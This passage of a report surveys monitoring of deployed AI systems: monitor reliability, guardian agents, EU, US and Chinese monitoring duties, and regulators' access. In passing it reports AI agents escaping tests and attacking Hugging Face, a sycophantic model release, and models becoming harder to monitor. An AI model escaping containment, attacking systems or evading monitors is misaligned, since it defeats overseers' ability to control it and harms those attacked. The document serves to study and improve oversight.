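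Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, but OpenAI subsequently reported a substantial decrease in a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

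### Who guards the guardians?

If the assistant needs a monitor because it makes mistakes, the monitor needs one too, and so on without end. Etzioni and Etzioni, in Communications of the ACM, end this regress by giving humans the "ultimate say" over both operational and oversight systems. They argue that every system should have an on/off switch, because the people who build and use these systems are responsible for them.

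But the same article argues for oversight software on the grounds that "no mortal can monitor these changes, let alone in real time". A person who can't follow what the assistant does can't easily tell when its monitor is wrong. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that investigators of the Hugging Face incident used AI to read the agents' records, and had OpenAI raise their processing limit to 400 million tokens a minute. It would take over a million people reading at ordinary speed to keep up with that much text. The investigators were then left wondering whether the AI had told them the truth about the agents.

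People can check the AI readers' work without reading everything, however. If the AI readers make 10,000 claims about the records, investigators can check a random 300 of those claims against the originals. If all 300 hold up, probably fewer than about 1% of the claims are false. This check doesn't detect omissions, so the investigators would also have to read some records from scratch.

The regress also becomes more manageable if each layer is simpler than the one below it. The benefits office can't prove that its classifier applies the benefit rules correctly, but it can write a program, short enough to read in a few minutes, that feeds the classifier 20 planted errors an hour and counts the misses. Suppose the classifier normally misses 5% of these errors. If the program pages someone whenever the classifier misses five or more in an hour, it will raise a false alarm about once in 16 days.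 If a fault raises the miss rate to 50%, the program will page someone within the hour 99% of the time.

A simple program that tests the monitor with planted cases should run separately, with its own passwords and a log that the assistant can't alter. Otherwise one fault or break-in could disable both the assistant's monitor and the check on it. The program detects only failures on the planted cases, so someone still has to decide whether those cases represent the errors that matter.

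People can keep final authority without following every action, as long as they control the rules, see evidence of how well the monitor works, and can stop the system. Only the program's automatic steps can prevent harm that happens within seconds, because people can't intervene that quickly.

### Guardian agents

Some firms now sell this kind of oversight as a product. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, calls AI tools that supervise other AI "guardian agents". It divides them into reviewers, which check content; monitors, which track actions for follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions as they occur. Gartner predicts that guardian agents will make up at least 10–15% of the AI agent market by 2030, arguing that "humans cannot keep up". In its May 2025 poll of 147 technology executives, 28% had already deployed AI agents, and most of those had deployed fewer than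 a dozen.

In its first market guide to these products, from February 2026, Gartner argues that firms will need guardian agents that are independent of any one platform. The guide is quoted in a Hacker News article contributed by Orchid Security, which sells identity and access controls for AI agents. The argument is that a cloud provider can supervise agents on its own systems but can't track them when they call tools or hand over tasks elsewhere. This is reasonable, and customers also have reason to want a monitor from a different firm than the one that supplies the model being checked.

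But Orchid profits if readers accept the argument, and Gartner sells advice on the same market. A sales forecast is also not evidence that the products catch much. According to the guide, current deployments are mainly prototypes or pilots. Orchid concedes in its article that a gateway, which checks agents' traffic at a central point, can give a false sense of security if some traffic bypasses it.

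A guardian agent from an independent vendor may still miss the same errors as the assistant if both run on the same model, or on models with similar training. Before buying, the benefits office should ask which model the product uses and test the product on planted cases that the vendor hasn't seen.

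## What the law requires firms to monitor

The managers of the benefits office in these examples chose to monitor its assistant, but other organisations have less choice. In the European Union, the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. US bank regulators have published guidance on how banks should monitor their models, and China requires providers of companion chatbots to detect users in distress. These rules differ in who must monitor, what they must look for, who sets the tolerance, and what must happen after a breach.

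### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. These products can include medical devices.

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and its agent, which can change the status of claims, counts as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* then requires the agent's provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the agent still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover how the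 agent interacts with other AI systems, which could include a classifier that screens its letters. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the agent's technical documentation.

Article 72 requires the provider to check the agent against the Act's general requirements, which address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. It doesn't set an error rate, a sample size or a threshold, so the provider has to decide how much deviation is too much. If the agent no longer complies, the provider must take corrective action under Article 20. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces part of the Act, also lists a duty to keep the agent's automatic logs when the provider controls them.

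As the deployer, the office must monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use" supplied by the provider, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

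The office must also suspend the agent, and notify the provider and the regulator, if it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This threshold is low because it doesn't require proof, but it is also vague. If the cumulative sum for housing questions crosses its limit, the duty manager could reasonably argue either way about whether the threshold has been met. Article 26 mentions no response milder than suspension. An office that suspended the whole agent to comply might do more harm than one that only withheld answers on the affected topic.

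How well a deployer can monitor an AI system depends on the provider's instructions. If they recommend reviewing 1,000 random decisions a day and explain what to do when 20 are wrong, the deployer has a working program. A deployer could probably comply with a recommendation for "periodic review of outputs" by doing very little.

Putting duties on both parties makes statistical sense, because the provider can see patterns that no single deployer can. Suppose 40 offices use the same agent and each reviews 250 decisions a day. With an error rate of 1%, each office's estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. If the provider pools all 10,000 reviews, the margin falls to about 0.2 points. But the Act doesn't guarantee that the provider will get the data. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers", and under Article 26, deployers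 inform providers "where relevant". Law enforcement agencies don't have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may learn little about its errors in live use.

### When the European duties begin

These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for products covered by Annex I to August 2, 2028. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

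The new dates apply to only part of the Act. They postpone Article 26 but not Article 72, which is in a later chapter and has formally applied since August 2, 2026. Article 72 seems to have had nothing to apply to, because the postponed part includes both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements against which the provider would monitor it.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before those dates can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the benefits office started using its agent in November 2027, it could therefore go almost three years without any monitoring duty under the Act, and a private firm could go without one indefinitely.

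This exemption for unchanged systems fits poorly with the reasons for monitoring, because an unchanged system can still get worse, as when the assistant keeps quoting the March housing rules in April. The exemption also gives providers a reason to describe updates as minor. Vendors often release new versions of the underlying language model, so it will matter a great deal whether a new version counts as a significant design change.

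The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans, instead of adopting a harmonised template. The guidance is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations, but regulators may find it harder to compare providers' plans.

Some industries can reuse the monitoring they already do. If a hospital's head-scan tool is a medical device with an existing post-market plan, its provider can add the AI Act's elements to that plan, provided the result is equally protective. Banks and other financial institutions that deploy a high-risk system meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

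A regulator can penalise a provider that ignores its duties. When the same firm made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, that regulator is now usually the Commission's AI Office, which can order the provider to give it access to the system and can fine the provider for infringements. National authorities would still supervise the benefits office.

Providers of general-purpose models can also rely on a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate. However, the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act.

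### A ban that calls for output screening

A ban that takes effect on December 2, 2026 may be the European rule closest to requiring an automated oversight program. It prohibits providers from marketing AI systems in the EU that are intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

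The Omnibus's examples of safeguards include several forms of the screening described earlier, such as output controls, classifiers that filter content, and tools for detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can do this by changing a filter. For open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, the legislators expect only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the model.

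Under the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it, but the ban doesn't specify a miss rate. If a service receives 1,000 requests a day for prohibited images and its filter misses 5% of them, it produces 50 such images a day. Whether that is a sufficient reduction depends partly on what the best competing filters achieve, so a filter may become inadequate as competitors improve, even if its own miss rate stays the same.

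### Bank models in the United States

US regulators have given banks guidance on monitoring for much longer, though they wrote it with statistical models in mind, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied, as appropriate, to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026.

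The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank compare its models' outputs with actual outcomes and keep checking whether each model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. When errors are material, or when deviations persistently fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

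The bank sets those thresholds. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 260 do. That exceeds the limit of 250 at a bank that tolerates 25% more defaults than predicted, but not the limit of 300 at a bank that tolerates 50% more. Even the stricter bank might wait another year to see whether the deviation persists.

The guidance recommends checking thresholds through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. Such standing would have helped OpenAI's expert testers, who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o but could not stop its release. The regulators also advise banks to consider risks across several models at once, since models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail together. They advise banks to monitor vendors' models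 too, even if the vendor won't disclose the code.

The guidance is not compulsory. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may act if the bank manages its models so poorly that this leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. KPMG (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, interprets the change the same way.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Their caution is understandable, but for now the guidance is least specific about the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. For example, a bank has detailed advice on monitoring a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not on monitoring a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. The regulators expect the bank to work out suitable controls for the chatbot from its own risk management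 practices. According to KPMG, they plan to ask the industry for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### Companion chatbots in China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them on April 10, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. The benefits assistant would probably be exempt too.

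IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the rules' main requirements as detecting emotional distress, intervening in a crisis and curbing addictive use. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* summarises Article 13 as requiring providers to promptly identify security risks to users and take emergency measures. "Security" probably translates a Chinese word that also means safety.

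These rules therefore require providers to monitor users as well as the chatbot's replies. A program that scores only the replies could miss a suicidal user whose messages get polite, harmless answers. To find that user, the provider has to score users' messages, and to limit addictive use it has to track how long and how often people talk to the chatbot. Monitoring conflicts with privacy more severely here than at the benefits office, because people may tell a companion chatbot things they tell nobody else.

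As IAPP and Digital Policy Alert summarise them, the duties are qualitative, so the provider has to choose a threshold. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them the user is in acute distress. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 900 of those users but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, producing about 10,900 alerts. At a higher threshold, it catches only 500 users but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, producing about 1,000 alerts. At five minutes an alert, the low threshold requires about 130 reviewers a day and the high one about 12. The provider could claim to detect emotional distress at either threshold, although it would miss 100 distressed users a day at the low one and 500 at the high one.

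The best threshold depends on the intervention. The provider can show a helpline number at the low threshold, because showing it to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm. It can reserve a call from a trained person for users who score above the high threshold.

### Who chooses the tolerance

The table compares the five sets of duties.

| Rule | Who monitors | What they monitor | Whose tolerance | What follows a breach |
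|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Performance and continued compliance | The provider's, within general requirements | Corrective action |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's operation | The provider's instructions and the deployer's judgement of risk | Notify the provider and regulator, and suspend use |
| AI Act, ban on sexual imagery | Provider | Prohibited outputs and reported misuse | "Reasonable and adequate", judged by the state of the art | Correct the misuse |
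| US bank guidance (2026) | Bank, by recommendation | Models' outputs against real outcomes | The bank's | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
| China's rules on human-like services | Provider | Users' distress, addictive use and safety | The provider's reading of a qualitative duty | Intervene in a crisis or take emergency measures |

The state does not set a maximum rate of bad outputs in any of the five. The exception among the rules discussed so far is the 90% pass rate in China's standard for generative AI, which is formally a recommendation. The numbers in the European and American texts mostly concern administration. For example, a deployer must keep logs for six months, and the bank guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

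Regulators have good reason not to set a maximum error rate. A 1% error rate might be excellent for an assistant that explains benefit rules and unacceptable for a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A single limit for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other, and regulators would have to revise it as the technology improved. Firms also know more than regulators do about how their systems fail.

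But a firm that sets its own tolerance may count only its own costs. In the earlier example, leaving out the claimants' losses raised the benefits office's threshold for withholding an answer from 1% to 10%. A firm under commercial pressure could choose the higher threshold and still comply with most of the rules in the table.

A regulator could instead require each firm to declare a tolerance of its own choosing. The bank guidance comes closest to this, since a bank has to set thresholds before it can compare deviations with its "established performance thresholds". If providers had to publish their tolerances, customers could compare them, and a regulator could ask why one firm's was ten times as high as its competitors'.

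### Evidence of compliance

There is little evidence on how many firms monitor the AI they deploy. Firms don't have to comply with the European duties on high-risk systems yet, so it is too early to measure compliance. Dolin and colleagues cite a discouraging figure of 9% for US AI health tools, but this is the share with surveillance plans, not the share that are monitored. A hospital might closely monitor a tool that came without a plan, or ignore the plan that came with another.

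About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended NIST's workshops, according to Rao and colleagues. The workshops collected views, so they can't show what share of firms monitor their systems.

IAPP gives a practitioner's view of how firms were preparing for Article 26 before the Omnibus postponed it. It says most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but many can't prove that those policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some also present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. This is plausible, but IAPP gives no count of companies.

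A useful survey would ask firms how many outputs staff reviewed last month, how many alerts they received and when they last intervened. This would distinguish firms with a working program from those with only a policy. If the survey asked only whether firms monitor, an office that reads 20 AI outputs a month could truthfully say yes.

### Paperwork or detection?

One objection to monitoring duties is that they make firms produce documents without making them better at finding faults. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026), a lawyer in Malta, argues that the AI Act requires monitoring for which there are no settled methods. Firms often lack reliable correct answers to check live outputs against, and they have no standard way to detect drift in systems that can respond differently to the same input. A firm could therefore write a detailed plan, store millions of log entries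 and still miss a rise in errors.

Gauci bases the argument on NIST's report but states the problem more strongly. He writes that there are "no validated methodologies", whereas Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods "nascent". The difference matters because some methods, such as random sampling and confidence sequences, are well understood. These two methods don't require a new standard, but they do require people to label answers.

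The objection is stronger for harms that are hard to label. Gauci points out that usage data are an unreliable guide to what users intend, and that their feedback is often biased or too sparse. This problem affects China's rules more than the European ones. A caseworker can check whether an answer about housing support was wrong, but a reviewer who reads a sad message to a companion chatbot may not be able to tell whether the user is in danger, describing a film or writing fiction.

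One reply is that some of the paperwork is necessary for detection. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI had stored the agents' records. If the benefits office received a decision contradicting an agent's action six weeks later, it could still use a log to find out what the agent did. The legal minimum of six months may be too short for some cases, though. An office that deletes its logs after six months will have nothing to examine if a claimant's appeal takes eight. Article 26 also calls for a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a careful office would keep its logs longer.

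Keeping logs doesn't help detect problems unless the logs are reviewed. Article 26 specifies a minimum time for keeping them but not how often anyone must read them, and an office with 100,000 entries a day would accumulate more than 18 million in six months. The duties to analyse data actively and to give overseers authority are the most likely to improve detection. IAPP similarly considers an organisational chart weaker evidence of oversight than a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That evidence is also paperwork, but a firm must set up much of a working program to produce all of it.

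Suppose two providers submit monitoring plans. The first promises to "monitor accuracy on an ongoing basis and take appropriate action". The second promises to have people review 1,000 random decisions a day, to alert a duty manager when 20 or more are wrong, and to test its classifier every week on 500 planted errors. A regulator would find it very hard to show that the first provider had broken its promise, but could show that the second had if, for example, people reviewed only 300 decisions on some days.

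The Commission could encourage plans of the second kind through the template it has to publish by September 2027. The template could include fields for each provider's signal, tolerance and threshold, the monitor's measured false alarm and miss rates, and the name of someone who can suspend the system. The template will be voluntary, so providers with weak monitoring could choose not to use it, but a regulator could then ask them why.

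## What government agencies monitor themselves

Government agencies use AI themselves and oversee AI that private firms run. An agency can read its own system's logs at any time, but for a private system it usually relies on later reports from the firm or on tests of the model outside of real use.

### The US rules for agencies' own AI

If the benefits office were a US federal agency, its monitoring duties would come from memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. AI that decides who gets federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact, so the office's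 agent, which can change the status of a claim, would probably count. The assistant might not, because it only answers questions, although a wrong answer can stop someone from applying.

Agencies must test high-impact systems and have people periodically review them, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use, which is close to a definition of drift. But the memorandum doesn't specify a signal, tolerance or frequency, and it requires "ongoing" monitoring, which is weaker than continuous monitoring. An office that reviewed 200 decisions every three months could plausibly claim to comply.

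Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet them. They also need a plan for suspending a system that performs below an appropriate level, and the system must have a fail-safe where practicable. According to a footnote, a safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can approve the action, much as the office's program withholds an answer before a caseworker sees it.

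An agency can avoid these duties in three ways. First, its chief AI officer can waive a required practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Second, small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Third, the agency can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. It must document that decision but doesn't need outside approval. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

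### What the agencies disclosed

Agencies list their uses of AI in an annual inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies labelled 12% of the entries high-impact. They put another 110, about one for every four labelled high-impact, in a new category for uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but the agency has ruled are not.

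Many agencies justified these rulings by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said it could serve as a loophole. She proposed asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to establish. If a caseworker at the benefits office approves nearly everything the agent recommends, the caseworker formally makes the decisions, but the agent's errors would still affect claimants.

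For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies around the April deadline what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every AI use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

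Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to monitor them under the memorandum. The Department of Energy did this with two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Either change may have been correct, since a tool that drafts emails is seldom used to make decisions. But reclassifying a system, like raising a tolerance, resolves a compliance problem without improving the system.

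Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop. Homeland Security uses AI in Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by comparing their photographs with a database. The public can't tell whether the department monitors the app closely.

These inventories are self-reports, not audits. An unofficial tally, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, finds that for each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies stated nothing. Compliance may be better than that figure suggests, because some agencies have no high-impact uses to report on. A completed field can show that an agency has a monitoring process, but not how many errors the process misses. The information is also old by the time it is published. A 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline for the 2025 inventories from December 2 to January 28, and OMB published its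 combined version months later.

### Australia's alert levels

*Statement 37* of Australia's technical standard advises agencies to decide what information needs a real-time alert, who should receive each alert, and whether to send it by text message or email. It also recommends automating the monitoring and alerts, and restricting access to sensitive information by role.

For the benefits office, this could be a one-page list. A 0.9% error rate sends an email to the team that maintains the assistant. A 1% rate sends a text message to the duty manager, and a single confirmed leak of personal data also alerts the privacy officer. With such a list, the alert at six on a Friday evening would reach someone who knew it was meant for her.

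Statement 37 lists only what agencies "should" do. In the next statement, the Digital Transformation Agency sets out what they "must" do: monitor performance and drift against predefined metrics, check inputs and outputs for misuse and leaks, and assess whether human oversight works. Unusually, agencies must also look for unintended consequences, which typically includes checking for missing data, such as a group of people who have stopped using the system. This could reveal claimants who gave up after a discouraging answer, whom a classifier reading the remaining answers would miss.

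An agency could therefore meet the compulsory part by charting its error rate every week without deciding what rate would trigger an alert. The American memorandum, by contrast, requires agencies to shut down non-compliant systems but includes little about how a program would detect a fault. An agency that combined the Australian approach to alerts with the American deadline would have a better program than either document requires.

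### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has supervised the most advanced general-purpose models with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can request information, ask for access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves these powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

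Article 92 gives the Office the power closest to monitoring, letting it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says that they can get access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, or to its source code. The Office needs some sign of trouble before it evaluates a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that an evaluation can begin when a provider has supplied insufficient information, or when the Office's scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk.

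So far, the EU's AI Office has mostly requested information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and says that one set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models on the market. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

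On November 6, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

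Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both firms in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research activities, which may complicate the case because the agents escaped during internal tests.

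The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise. It would then depend less on what providers choose to tell it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone won't be enough, because providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The AI Office could read that a model passed a test without learning how many failures the provider would have accepted. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers reveal such choices without dictating them.

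### Crash reports and adverse events

Other regulators collect reports after something goes wrong. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required firms to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, firms must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them and many lesser ones monthly. NHTSA does not monitor the software's decisions as the vehicle makes them, so it gets no crash report when a car runs a red light without hitting anything. The reports also omit the distance each fleet has driven, so ten crashes in a month could come from a dangerous fleet of 100 cars or a safe one of 10,000.

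The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database, MAUDE, of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one, and clinicians and patients can report too. The true delay can be much longer, because if the head-scan tool misses a bleed, someone has to discover it and then realise that software had cleared the scan. A hospital that blames the radiologist may never report the tool. The FDA cautions that the number of reports can't show how often a device fails.

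### Tests of copies

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, test advanced models themselves, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, under their earlier names, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results about four weeks after the release. The testers choose the questions and read the model's answers directly, so they don't have to rely on the developer's summary. These tests don't cover the answers that members of the public receive.

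Testing a copy can reveal a model's capabilities, but it can miss faults in the service built around the model. In August 2025, Anthropic sent some requests to misconfigured servers while the model itself stayed the same. A government tester with a separate copy would have found nothing wrong. The tester would also miss an instruction to keep answers short if the provider added it after the test.

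Access can also come late. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in late May. ENISA received Mythos 5 more than three months later, after disputes about the scope of the access and White House restrictions on foreign users. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get. An unnamed source said the UK institute didn't get it either.

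| Agency | What it receives | Outputs it reads directly | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, incident reports and answers to questions | None that it has made public, though it can request access | Weeks to months after an incident |
| NHTSA | Firms' crash reports | None routinely | Five days for the most serious crashes, longer for others |
| FDA | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions | None routinely | Generally up to 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event |
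| UK and US institutes | Access to models, often before release | Answers to their own tests | Results may appear weeks after release |
| ENISA | Access to selected models | Answers to its own tests | Over three months for Mythos 5 |

There is no public evidence that any of these agencies receives a live feed from a private AI system. The nearest thing under discussion is embedded evaluation, in which outside experts work inside a firm with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, announces a workshop on it for January 2027. The Commission asks whether the evaluators should see internal logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether their access should be continuous or periodic. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Neither arrangement is in operation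 yet.

### The case for watching directly

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems' capabilities and effects. Without it, a government depends on the firms it regulates to tell it what their systems do. The argument looks stronger after 2026, when the Commission had to learn of some incidents from newspapers. Uuk summarises a related argument from an open letter to EU leaders, that the EU needs people who can verify firms' claims, such as those about test results and computing power used, because the strictest duties on providers rest on the providers' own declarations.

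Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should help connect information about which products use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. The firm that trains a model may know little about the harm, and the person harmed may not know which model was involved.

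Suppose 20 benefits offices switch to a new version of the assistant. Each normally upholds about 50 complaints a month, and after the switch the average rises to 55. No single office would notice, because chance alone moves its count by about seven either way. But together the offices uphold 1,100 complaints instead of the expected 1,000, an excess of about three standard deviations. Detecting this requires combining the offices' complaints with the provider's record of which offices received the new version. Unlike a university or a newspaper, a government can require the offices and the provider to supply their data.

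However, a feed of a firm's alerts would cover only what the firm monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluation from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator connected to its alerts would have received a few warnings about network activity and the staff's plausible explanation for one of them. To learn more, the regulator would have needed the agents' records or a rule requiring the monitoring to cover evaluations.

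### Staff, access and secrecy

The most common objection, that agencies lack the people, is only partly right. An agency can estimate a chatbot's error rate from a random sample of 1,000 answers, with the same margin of error whether the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day or a billion. Reading that many every day for each of twenty large services would take about 83 reviewers, which is a substantial team but not an impossible one. By comparison, reading one in 10,000 answers from a single chatbot that gives a billion a day would occupy more than 400. To find rare harms, the agency would also need its own classifiers and people to check their alerts.

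Agencies already use software to make better use of limited staff. Michael Karanicolas's *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, examines how they use AI to detect possible violations and decide whom to investigate. A tool that ranks 10,000 businesses by risk lets 50 inspectors start with the likeliest offenders. Like any monitor, though, it can miss violations. If inspectors visit only the highly ranked businesses, they never find violations at the others, and next year's data will seem to confirm the ranking. If the agency chose businesses at random for perhaps one inspection in ten, it could estimate what the tool misses.

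Government monitoring can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. The shutdown that delayed the inventories for eight weeks held up only paperwork, but if an agency had been the only body monitoring a live system, alerts might have gone unread during the shutdown, so the firm's own program has to keep running whatever the agency does.

A lack of access to models is harder to fix with money. ENISA negotiated for three months over access to a single model, and a foreign government's restrictions complicated the talks. A provider can release several versions in that time. The Commission can now request access under threat of a fine, which should shorten such disputes, but it hasn't publicly tested how quickly a provider would comply.

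Secrecy is a separate problem, because records that would help a regulator may also help an attacker or a competitor. The Commission's workshop will cover when a provider may redact or delay an evaluator's findings, and whether the report should state that the missing material affects its conclusions. Requiring that statement would be valuable, because outsiders will trust the result more than they should if an evaluator can publish only "no serious concerns" while the provider removes the one passage about a monitor's miss rate.

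### Surveillance of users

The most serious objection is that a live feed of a chatbot's answers also reveals what people ask it. People tell chatbots about their debts, their politics and their crimes. A state that received this information to look for faulty answers could later search it for other purposes. Some people would stop asking questions, including some who most need answers.

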